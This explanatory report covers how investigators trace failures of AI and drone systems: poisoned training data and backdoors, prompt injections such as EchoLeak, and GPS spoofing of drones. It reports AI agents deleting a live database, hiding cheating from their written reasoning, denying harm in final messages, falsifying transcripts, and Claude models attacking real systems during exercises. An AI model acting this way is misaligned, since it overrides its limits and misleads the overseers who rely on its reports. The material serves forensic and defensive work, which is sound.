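In one of the two misses, a drone landed in the wrong place because its model had learned to report one false type of landing pad. On the slowest link, FIRA found two other poisoned categories but missed the one that caused the crash. In the other miss, FIRA recognised a poisoned tracking model at 0.1 and 0.3 megabits a second but not at 0.2. The neuron groups sent after the first 70 at 0.2 behaved mostly normally and hid the signs of poisoning in those 70. Investigators could guard against this by scanning several subsets of the groups.

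All the tests were simulations using one kind of image-recognition network. Huang and colleagues also assume a secure, unjammed radio link, which a drone hunting tanks might not have.

### Tracing one wrong answer to the training data

When investigators have the training data, they can try to find the examples that caused the model's mistake. One approach is to estimate the influence of each example separately, but poisoned examples usually work as a group, so the effect of any one is small and hard to measure. Shan and colleagues tried this approach with a standard technique called influence functions. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, both precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) were below 69%. On a set of 1.3 million larger images, the calculation was still unfinished after 15 days on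 four graphics processors.

Their own method, Poison Forensics, starts with everything under suspicion and clears innocent groups:

1. For each training example, calculate how the model's final layer would shift if it had to forget that example, meaning that it gave every possible answer the same probability.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar shifts.
3. Adjust the model so that it forgets one cluster but stays accurate on the rest, then give it the input that it got wrong.
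4. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, clear that cluster. Otherwise, test the other one.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until nothing more can be cleared.

Confidence here is calculated from the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. In one attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 0.09, equivalent to a probability of e^−0.09, or 91%. The loss fell to 0.02 (98%) after the model forgot an innocent cluster, but rose to 6.91 (0.1%) when it forgot a poisoned cluster instead.

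The method had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8% across nine combinations of attack and dataset. The CIFAR-10 attack poisoned about 5,000 images. At the reported 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall, the method would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean images. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

The method can also indicate whether poisoning was involved. Crafted inputs and natural errors depend on fine details of the model, so forgetting any large part of the training data tends to disrupt them. If the first round clears neither cluster, the investigator stops and looks for another cause. Shan and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 crafted inputs and 500 ordinary errors, and it attributed none of them to poisoning. FIRA lacks this kind of test. The method doesn't distinguish crafted inputs from natural errors, so investigators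 still need to vary the image to tell them apart.

Attackers who tried to hide their poisoned data mostly made their attacks less effective. When they made poisoned face images resemble clean ones on the features the method measures, its precision fell only to 95.9%, while the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%. A "false flag" is more worrying, because the attacker crafts an error that the method would trace to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues didn't test for this, and they advise having a person confirm any finding before acting on it.

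### Unbalanced data and many suppliers

These results came mostly from datasets with similar numbers of examples in each class. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested Poison Forensics on 20,431 images in which some classes were much larger than others. They poisoned a tenth of the images so that the model would give the label of a large class. Poison Forensics found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. It therefore flagged about 3,500 clean images and 2,000 poisoned ones, so nearly two in three flags were wrong. This is probably because clean examples of a common class also push the model towards that class's label.

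Jia and colleagues' own method, FLForensics, flagged 0.8% of the clean images in the same test and missed 0.5% of the poisoned ones. They designed it for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. Suppose 100 delivery companies train a landing model in this way. The server saves the updates at regular checkpoints. After a failure, it calculates how far each company's updates would have lowered the loss on the wrong answer:

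score = −(sum over checkpoints of learning rate × loss gradient · company's update)

The gradient shows how the loss changes as the weights change, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score means the company's updates pushed the model towards calling the skylight a pad.

An honest company that photographs many landing pads can also get a high score, because its updates make the model more likely to label any image "landing pad". FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, for a random image labelled "landing pad", and divides it by the first. Suppose a group of attackers scores 8 on the skylight and 1 on the random image, and an equally large group of honest companies scores 6 and 9. The ratios are 0.125 for the attackers and 1.5 for the honest companies. The cutoff is the ratio for both groups together, (1 + 9) ÷ (8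 + 6) = 0.71, so FLForensics flags only the attackers, whose ratio is below it.

In the main tests, a fifth of the participants were malicious. FLForensics wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest participants and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. When it used only the first score, it typically flagged 10% or more of the honest participants.

However, the method's cutoff is an average of the suspects' own ratios, so at least one suspect group always falls at or below it, and the method flags that group even after an ordinary error. Investigators should first use Jia and colleagues' separate check, which treats an error as unrelated to poisoning if the two scores are similar in every suspect group. The check correctly classified 96% of 50 errors caused by poisoning and 98% of 50 other errors.

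In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) consider data owners who train a model together under encryption, so that none of them sees another's data. They point out that if two owners supplied the same poison, methods that make the model forget one owner's data at a time do not remove the error, because the other owner's poison is still in place.

UTrace instead scores each training example by how closely it pushed the model in the same direction as the wrong answer, regardless of how many copies exist. It then averages only an owner's highest scores. If 5 of an owner's 5,000 examples are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score 0, the average over all of them is 0.0009, too low to notice, but the average of the top five is 0.9. Rose and colleagues set the accusation threshold using errors made by unpoisoned models, so that only 0.1% of those errors would lead to an accusation.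 They report that UTrace was effective against ten attacks on image, text and malware models.

Investigators can check a trace from any of these methods by removing the flagged examples and retraining the model. The error might disappear merely because the model had less data, so they should also retrain after removing the same number of other examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses such controls, with three training runs for each.

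### Poison in the documents a model looks up

Many language models answer questions using documents they retrieve, so an attacker can plant a false document without touching the training data. This kind of attack is easier to trace, because the log can show which documents the model received. *TracLLM* (2025) starts from a wrong answer and looks for the texts that led to it. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search to the responsible characters within a document.

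Accuracy claims for these tools need the same care as FIRA's. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports detecting over 90% of attacks on nearly every model tested and a false-alarm rate below 10%, but the two figures come from different settings. With a single setting chosen to balance the two, the detection rate stayed above 80%. On the model where the method worked best, it detected over 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate just above 10%.

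Code-completion models are harder to investigate. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) explains that their developers don't keep the gradients that some tracing methods need, and that there are no retrieved documents to search.

### Why a trigger is weak proof of intent

A model can acquire something like a backdoor by accident. If most training photographs of landing pads happen to include an orange cone, the model may learn that a cone means a pad. A scanner would then report the cone as a trigger, although nobody planned it. FIRA's results contain a weak example. In two of the four missions, the researchers' trigger produced the wrong answer in 2% to 6% of images before they had poisoned anything.

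After the poisoning, the complete models gave the wrong answer on 61% and 96% of images in those missions. An increase that large shows that training during the flight taught the models to respond to the trigger. Investigators can make a similar comparison by using the same program to train a second model on trusted data. If the cone causes errors equally often in both models, the suspect data probably didn't introduce the problem.

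Even a clear increase doesn't show that anyone meant to cause it. Suppose every tank in a unit carried the same insignia, and the crews later painted over it for a parade. The drone would learn the same shortcut and lose the tanks in the same way, but the cause would be changed operating conditions.

The training examples may be more revealing. If 300 pictures of skylights have the label "landing pad", a tired worker may have mislabelled them. If all 300 also contain the same cone, digitally pasted into the same corner, an accident is much harder to believe. Upload records might identify the account that supplied the pictures, though someone could have stolen its password.

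## Investigating failures of AI software agents

Tampering with training data is only one way to make an AI software agent fail. Suppose the delivery company also uses an agent to answer customers' emails and pay refunds. A customer complains about a late parcel that cost £9 to send, and the agent refunds £900. If the company kept full logs, investigators can read everything the agent received and wrote, but they still have to work out what caused the mistake.

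An agent has four main parts. A language model reads text and writes the next step. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Surrounding code, often called scaffolding, assembles the model's input and carries out its commands. The agent acts through tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment system. Several problems could produce the £900 refund.

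| Explanation | In the refund case | What to examine | What to change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | White text on a white background in the email asks for £900 | The email exactly as the model received it | Replace the hidden text with neutral text |
| Defect in training or code | An update made the model too eager to please, or the code misplaced a decimal point | Model version, change log, the code's own log | Restore the previous version |
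| Changed tool or website | The payment system switched from pence to pounds, so "900" now means £900 | Tool version and instructions, values sent and returned | Restore the old tool |
| Unclear request | The system prompt says to compensate customers generously and sets no limit | System prompt and user's request | State a limit |
| Action nobody asked for | The agent overpays to avoid a bad review | The agent's task, permissions and full list of actions | Remove the mention of reviews |

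The hidden text would be adversary manipulation. An attacker who takes over a tool and alters it has also manipulated the agent, but a payment company that changes its units for its own reasons has changed the operating conditions. The last row describes behaviour without giving its cause, so investigators who reach it still have to ask whether the training, the instructions or the permissions made the action likely.

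Investigators who rely on security research could overestimate how often attackers cause agent failures. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 public reports of agent incidents and selected 199 in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. Of the 89 that were attacks demonstrated by researchers on real products, 76 were prompt injections. Of the 72 that harmed people or organisations in ordinary use, only 2 were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. The collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed and published, so it may undercount successful data thefts, which can go unnoticed.

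Investigators should also confirm that the agent did what people say it did. When Wang, Alam and colleagues compared the 253 reports with more detailed sources, they corrected 76. Two more conflicted with their sources, including one with a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

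### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt the methods that aviation investigators use for human error. They sort possible causes into three categories:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing hidden instructions.
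- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The researchers use these as labels for behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. For example, if the payment system switched to pounds and announced the change in a message to the agent, the switch is a contextual factor. If the agent received the message and still sent "900", it made a cognitive error. If the scaffolding cut the message off before the model received it, that is a system factor, and retraining the model would not help.

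Investigators need different records for each category. Change logs, system prompts and scaffolding logs help them check whether system factors contributed. For contextual factors, they need the user's request, all outside text that the model received, and the version, permissions and state of each tool. Evidence of cognitive errors comes mainly from the model's outputs and any reasoning it wrote down. To rerun the incident, investigators also need access to the same model version with the same settings.

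The supplier may keep these records only briefly, or not at all. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. The delivery company should therefore keep its own logs and, as soon as it discovers the refund, ask its supplier to preserve the rest.

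### The Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit

In 2025 the security company Aim found a way to extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's emails and documents. Aim's researchers sent an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email, it followed the instructions, gathered other data it could access and encoded that data in a web request that an attacker could observe. The user did not have to click on anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and said it knew of no attacks on customers that had used it.

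Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to the public information about EchoLeak. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the malicious text nor stopped confidential data from leaving. The contextual factor was a malicious email in a mailbox that Copilot could read. They can't settle on one cognitive error, because Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer labelling of outside text might help in the first case but probably not in the second.

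To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and any written reasoning. They would also need the change log for Microsoft's defences, to check whether the fix addressed the cause or only blocked this email. Microsoft has not published these details.

Some of the evidence may exist only on the supplier's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related exploit of ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, in which the service itself sent the request carrying the stolen data. The victim's browser and office computers might have no record of that request. A company that searched only its own machines could wrongly conclude that no data had been stolen.

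Wang, Alam and colleagues tried to reproduce EchoLeak with other models and failed. One model flagged the injected request as an attack and refused it. Their failure casts little doubt on the original finding, because they did not have Copilot's scaffolding or the model Copilot used at the time.

### Two failures without an outside attacker

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company noticed the problem within days, changed the system prompt as a stopgap on the night of 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

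Going back to the old version gave more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it said that the update had combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they "may have played a part" in the problem. OpenAI believed that they had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check, and that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably added to the shift.

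OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that separated the changes. Testing every combination of three changes would require eight trained models, and the update contained more than three. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to do some work of this kind by removing parts of the training data to measure their influence. METR also recommends rerunning the models, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff.

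The update had also passed OpenAI's pre-release tests, but none of them specifically measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Investigators should therefore read testers' comments as well as scores, and shouldn't rule out a training defect just because a model passed its tests.

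The cause was much easier to locate in May 2025, when Grok, xAI's chatbot, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI traced the behaviour to a change in the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Because the system prompt accompanies every conversation, one instruction there can affect answers on other subjects. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its code review and had since been reversed.

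xAI did not publicly identify who made the change or explain why. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The change was deliberate, so it was not a fault as defined here, although the weak review process was. Whether it counts as adversary manipulation depends on whether the person was trying to harm the system or thought the new instruction was an improvement.

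xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. The Decoder (2025) reports that it published Grok's system prompts after the May incident, but did not clarify whether the same change explained Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll. Outsiders could test that themselves if they had the altered prompt and the same version of the model.

### Running the task with and without the suspect text

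A language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent given identical inputs may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose the refund agent overpays half the time whatever the email contains. An investigator who deletes the hidden text and reruns the task once has an even chance of getting a correct refund, and might then wrongly blame the text for the overpayment.

The removal test avoids this by running the task many times with the suspect text and many times without it. It is a form of the counterfactual replay used for vehicles. The delivery company could restore the mailbox and tools to their earlier state, connect a dummy payment system, and run the agent 20 times on the original email. It could then replace the hidden text with harmless text of the same length and run the agent 20 more times. Suppose the agent overpays in 18 of the first 20 runs and 1 of the second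 20.

If the hidden text made no difference, the 19 failures would be scattered at random among the 40 runs. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would put at least 18 of them in the group with the text. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability is

(C(20, 18) × C(20, 1) + C(20, 19) × C(20, 0)) ÷ C(40, 19)

= (190 × 20 + 20 × 1) ÷ 131,282,408,400

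which is about 1 in 34 million. The text therefore almost certainly affected the refund in this set-up, raising the failure rate from about 5% to about 90%. The one failure without it suggests that the agent has another, smaller problem. With only three runs of each kind, even a perfect split of three failures against none would arise by chance 1 time in 20.

Like any replay, the test can't show who wrote the text or why, and it works only if the investigator changes nothing else. Removing the whole email, for instance, also removes the customer's complaint, so the agent has no reason to pay anything.

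Wang, Alam and colleagues used this approach on a large scale. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, sometimes in more than one version, with fake data and a control that removed only the suspected cause. In one incident, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In the rebuilt version, the tests that the agent runs to check its work wipe the live database, while the control's tests use a temporary one. Current models deleted the live records in about half of the runs where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control runs.

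Across all 108 rebuilt versions, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Wang, Alam and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the versions, but they count any version in which some model caused harm at least once, even an older model or one tested after they had adjusted the set-up. In the main runs, only 32 of the 108 versions showed a statistically clear difference from the control.

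The same method can separate several causes of one failure. The researchers took 208 harmful runs, stopped each at the first harmful step, and had the model choose that step again five times under each of several edits. At least one edit halved the rate of harm in 118 runs, and more than one did in 62 of those. Removing an attacker's text halved the rate in 13 runs. Removing the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it, did so in 63, so investigators should test the user's instructions as well as any suspicious text.

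### Tracing an output to its source

An agent may read hundreds of passages before it makes a mistake. Testing 200 passages one at a time, with 20 runs each, would take 4,000 runs. Tracing tools can reduce the number of passages to test by estimating which ones influenced the output most.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each piece of the input contributes as the model writes each word. Averaging over a whole passage dilutes the signal, so the tool averages only the highest weights in each passage. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages. This helps when an attacker has planted two passages that would each be enough to cause the output. A simple removal test fails in that case, as it does when a crash has two sufficient causes, because removing either one leaves the other in place. The two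 passages also divide the model's attention, but if each subset contains half the passages, about half the subsets will contain exactly one of the two, so the other can't draw attention away from it.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, 95% of the passages AttnTrace flagged were malicious, and it flagged 95% of the malicious passages. Both figures were 80% for the older TracLLM. AttnTrace took around 10 seconds per case, while TracLLM took more than 100.

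These results depend on conditions that a real investigation may not meet. The researchers planted five malicious texts for each question and had the tool flag five passages. If an attacker had planted only one text, at least four of the five flags would have been wrong. If the failure were an ordinary error with no planted text, all five would have been wrong. The tool also needs access to the model's internal calculations. For closed models such as GPT-5, Wang, Geng and colleagues suggest using an open model as a stand-in, but the stand-in may respond to different passages. A high attention weight is only a reason to suspect a passage, so investigators should still use a removal test to confirm that the passage caused the failure.

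Other tools have narrower uses. *PromptLocate* (2025) looks for injected instructions, and its researchers tested it on an attack hidden across three consecutive product reviews. Wang, Geng and colleagues point out that it is ineffective against planted false information, because there is no instruction to find. They also warn against asking a model to cite the text it relied on, because injected instructions can make it cite the wrong passage.

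Sometimes investigators know that an agent read malicious material but not how the material got in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research summaries, produced a false one. Its log recorded the steps it took but not the individual function calls in its code. Even after the researchers had used the log to narrow the search, 1,518 calls could have let the false material in. Their tool, Origin, groups the code by the kind of source it reads, such as web pages or stored documents, so an analyst can search one group at a time. In eight incidents involving five applications, an analyst using Origin found the correct call every time.

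Origin needs the source code and some labels from the developers. It works only for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, which excludes agents whose model decides what to do next. In the GPT-Researcher case, the researchers also used the log to rule out altered web pages, although the log listed links to the pages and apparently didn't include their contents. A page can change after an agent reads it, so saved copies would be better evidence.

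When an agent that chooses its own steps fails, another model can read the record and propose a replacement action. *ReplayRCA* tests each proposal in five replays. Some runs would recover anyway, so it subtracts the success rate when the agent repeats its original action from the same point. On 62 repeatable failures in a simulated online shop, the best of 13 models improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. An action that makes a run succeed may come well after the original mistake, so a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the root cause.

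### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what developers call a chain of thought, and investigators can find useful leads there. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which an agent's plan to cheat on a programming task by skipping tests appeared in its reasoning. Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to leave such thoughts out while still cheating. Investigators should therefore ask whether the developer penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

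An agent's answers to later questions can be even less reliable. When a user asked Grok whether it had instructions to discuss "white genocide", it said it did not, according to CNBC reporting quoted by eWeek. xAI investigated and found that it did. Wang, Alam and colleagues found that the final message from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

If an agent doesn't mention a danger in its reasoning, that is also weak evidence that it had no information about the danger. Wang, Alam and colleagues examined 164 harmful runs by two models and found that the agent never named the danger in its text before acting. In 64 of those runs, it had already received a tool output that showed the danger.

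Anthropic had to revise an incident report in 2026, partly because it had relied too much on its models' written reasoning. The report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

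The later assessment focused on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly reached that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

The investigators then edited the transcript to test whether the stated belief explained the behaviour. Strengthening the evidence of a real system, at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, raised the share of reruns that acknowledged the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The rate of actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, none of the reruns continued with the upload by the original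 route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do it. The stated belief therefore explained most of the behaviour poorly, but certainty that the target was real did affect what the model did.

Another model in the incidents had stopped its attack after identifying a real company in its reasoning. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. The effect of changing the name supports the model's stated reason for stopping. The low rate also shows that the original outcome was unusually good, which investigators could not have known from reading the transcript.

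Anthropic's methods have weaknesses. The reruns used simulated tool responses, and other language models classified many of the results. The wording of follow-up questions also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators described the question as private and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training. It was also investigating its own product, though it has agreed to give METR access for an independent inquiry.

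Investigators should also check that the transcript is accurate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) evaluated transcripts from an incident at OpenAI and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. For the refund, the delivery company can compare the transcript with the payment provider's record, which the agent could not edit.

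## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

A crashed drone seldom leaves decisive evidence. Two or three explanations may still fit after the sensor tests and replays, and investigators then have to judge how probable each one is. They can use Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, which starts with how common each cause is and adjusts for how well it predicts the evidence.

### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

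In this invented example, spoofing causes 10% of drone losses in a certain area. The log contains a sudden position jump in 80% of the spoofing losses and 5% of the others. A drone has just gone down there, and its log contains a jump.

Out of 1,000 losses, 100 would be due to spoofing, and 80 of those would have a jump. Of the other 900, 45 would have one. The probability that a loss with a jump was due to spoofing is therefore 80 ÷ (80 + 45) = 64%.

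Odds are easier to work with when there are several pieces of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under spoofing divided by its probability under the other explanations. The odds of spoofing start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 80 ÷ 5 = 16, so the odds become 16 to 9, again a probability of 64%. Investigators then learn that the reported positions of nearby aircraft jumped in the same minute, which is 60 times as likely under spoofing as under the other explanations. The odds rise to 960 to 9, a probability of about 99%.

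Few operators have enough past losses to calculate such figures, so investigators usually have to ask experts for estimates. They should ask each expert separately and then repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest answers. If the ratio for the nearby aircraft were 10 instead of 60, the result would still be 95%, so a disagreement over that number would hardly matter.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

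An investigator can easily count the same evidence twice. The ground station's log also contains the jump, because the drone transmitted its position there. Multiplying by 16 again for that log gives 97%, though the investigator has learned nothing new. The overlap is less obvious when a second nearby aircraft also records a jump. The two jumps may share a cause, such as the network errors suspected in the ship data, so the ratio for the second might be 2, not 60. For each new item, the investigator should ask how much likelier it is under spoofing than otherwise, given everything already counted.

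The base rate also has to fit the place and time. With the same jump in the log, a base rate of 1% gives a 14% probability of spoofing, and a base rate of 40% gives 91%. Base rates can change within months. Yang reports in *What Did North Korea Aim for with GPS Signal Jamming?* that North Korea jammed southward for five consecutive days in late May and early June 2024. Later jamming usually pointed west at about 30% of the earlier strength, and the South Korean military thought it was aimed at drones. A rate calculated from the first period would not suit the second. The likelihoods also vary by place. On a street of towers, reflections might produce jumps in 40% of the losses not caused by spoofing, and a jump would then raise the probability of spoofing only from 10% to 18%.

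An opponent can deliberately make the likelihoods out of date. With the original figures, a log *without* a jump lowers the probability of spoofing from 10% to about 2%. Suppose the opponent learns to move positions slowly, so that only 5% of spoofings produce a jump. Jumps are then equally common under spoofing and its alternatives, and the probability should stay at 10% whether or not the log contains one. Investigators who keep the old figures will still report 2% for a log without a jump. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a spoofer that can carry out such an attack without leaving obvious clues.

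An opponent can also make faults look like attacks. If it jams every day, investigators will find jamming at the time of every crash, including crashes caused by worn-out motors. Evidence that the opponent could not access or predict, such as a third party's recording of the radio band, stays useful longer.

### Comparing failures across a fleet

Investigators can get some of the missing numbers from other machines of the same type. Failures clustered in one place or period suggest an attack or a local condition, while failures clustered in one software version or production batch suggest a fault. As with Tesla's mileage, investigators also need the number of flights, and they should look at place and version together.

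Suppose the delivery company's drones make 30,000 flights in a month, and 50 end in an emergency landing after a position error:

| | Old firmware | New firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour district | 4 in 1,000 flights | 36 in 9,000 flights |
| Everywhere else | 9 in 18,000 flights | 1 in 2,000 flights |

Both firmware versions fail 4 times per 1,000 flights in the harbour and 0.5 times elsewhere. The new firmware looks defective overall, with 3.4 failures per 1,000 flights against 0.7 for the old, because the company put it mostly on its harbour drones. The investigators should therefore examine the harbour. However, two of the four combinations of firmware and location contain very few failures, so the firmware could still have a modest effect.

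A cluster by place can mislead even after this check. All the harbour drones may use one depot, where a technician calibrates the compasses badly. A cluster in time may come from an update that every drone installed on the same night. Clusters by version can mislead too, because an attacker may exploit a weakness that only one version has, or tamper with the update itself. Scharre warns that many weapons of the same type could fail in the same way at once, whether from an attack or an ordinary software error. Many machines failing together is therefore not in itself evidence of an attack.

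The comparison is much weaker for small fleets. South Korea's army had three Heron reconnaissance drones. One crashed near Yangju, north of Seoul, in November 2024, and another hit a parked helicopter at a Yangju airfield in March 2025. The third had gone abroad for repairs to key components. The official explanations had little in common, even though the events looked like a cluster by place and model.

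The Korea Daily's *South Korean reconnaissance drone crashed after North Korean GPS attack* (2025) reports that investigators blamed jamming for the first crash. The drone was at 600 metres but registered 3,000, began its descent and hit the ground. Jamming normally removes a position instead of supplying a false one, so the finding must also explain the false altitude. Either the navigation software kept using a corrupted altitude, which is a design weakness, or somebody sent a counterfeit signal.

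The army blamed the second crash on gusts and ruled out jamming, operator error and equipment defects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cause of Army Drone and Helicopter Collision Accident Identified as 'Sudden Gust'*. The drone was making an emergency automatic landing at the time, but the article doesn't explain why. UAS Vision's *Unexpected Gust of Wind Caused Drone-Helicopter Crash in South Korea* adds that the drone belonged to a battalion in Yangju. The shared location may not be significant, since more drones crash in places where they fly most often.

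### The American drone that Iran obtained

On 29 November 2011, US operators lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone on a CIA mission. Nine days later, Iranian television showed the drone largely intact, with a dented wing and banners hiding the landing gear. Good Morning America reported early Iranian claims that Iran had shot the drone down and that an Iranian electronic warfare unit had helped bring it down with little damage.

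The detailed version came from one anonymous engineer, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the control link, which forced the drone onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. He said the two sites were at almost the same altitude, but the difference of a few metres damaged the drone's underside.

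US officials blamed a malfunction. Fox News, reporting on a ten-week CIA review, cited a former intelligence official who said one of the drone's three main data streams had begun sending bad information to its operator. A congressional official called it "a U.S. technical problem" and ruled out Iranian interference or jamming. But the investigators could not reproduce the malfunction, and they did not have the drone.

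Most of the public evidence fits both accounts about equally well:

| Evidence | If Iran took control | If the drone malfunctioned |
|---|---|---|
| It did not return to base | It flew to a place it took for its base | The automatic return failed |
| One data stream went wrong | A false position would disagree with other sensors | A broken sensor or software error would too |
| It was largely intact | It landed automatically | It glided down, or its operator landed it by mistake |
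| Its underside was damaged or hidden | The landing altitude was slightly wrong | The landing was rough |
| Nobody could reproduce the malfunction | There was none to reproduce | Investigators lacked the hardware |

An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* treated the evidence in the first row as a sign of a software or mechanical failure. That would be reasonable if the only alternative were a cut radio link. But the evidence is about equally likely under the engineer's story, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is near 1. The evidence in the last row slightly favours Iran's account.

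The argument therefore depends mainly on how hard the takeover would have been. Experts in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* named three obstacles: finding a stealth aircraft, jamming its encrypted GPS signal, and replacing that signal with a false one the drone would accept. Iran might have found the drone by detecting its radio signals with a jamming system bought from Russia. The encryption is a more serious obstacle, although one expert thought Iran might have got round it with Russian or Chinese help.

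These obstacles, like the Tornado's two identification modes, are not independent, so multiplying their overall probabilities would be misleading. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Iran had such help, and that each of the three steps had an 80% chance of success with help and 10% without. Each step then has a 24% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 1.4%. Calculating the cases with and without help separately and adding them gives 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³, or about 10%. These figures are invented, and they estimate only the chance that Iran could have done it, not the chance that it did.

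In June 2012, Shepard and colleagues tested part of the idea at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. From 620 metres away, their spoofer captured the GPS receiver of a small helicopter drone hovering at about 18 metres. The counterfeit signals indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it towards the ground until a safety pilot took over. A standard check for inconsistent satellites did not help, because the counterfeit signals all agreed with one another. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) gives the group's fuller analysis of the theory and practice of capturing drones.

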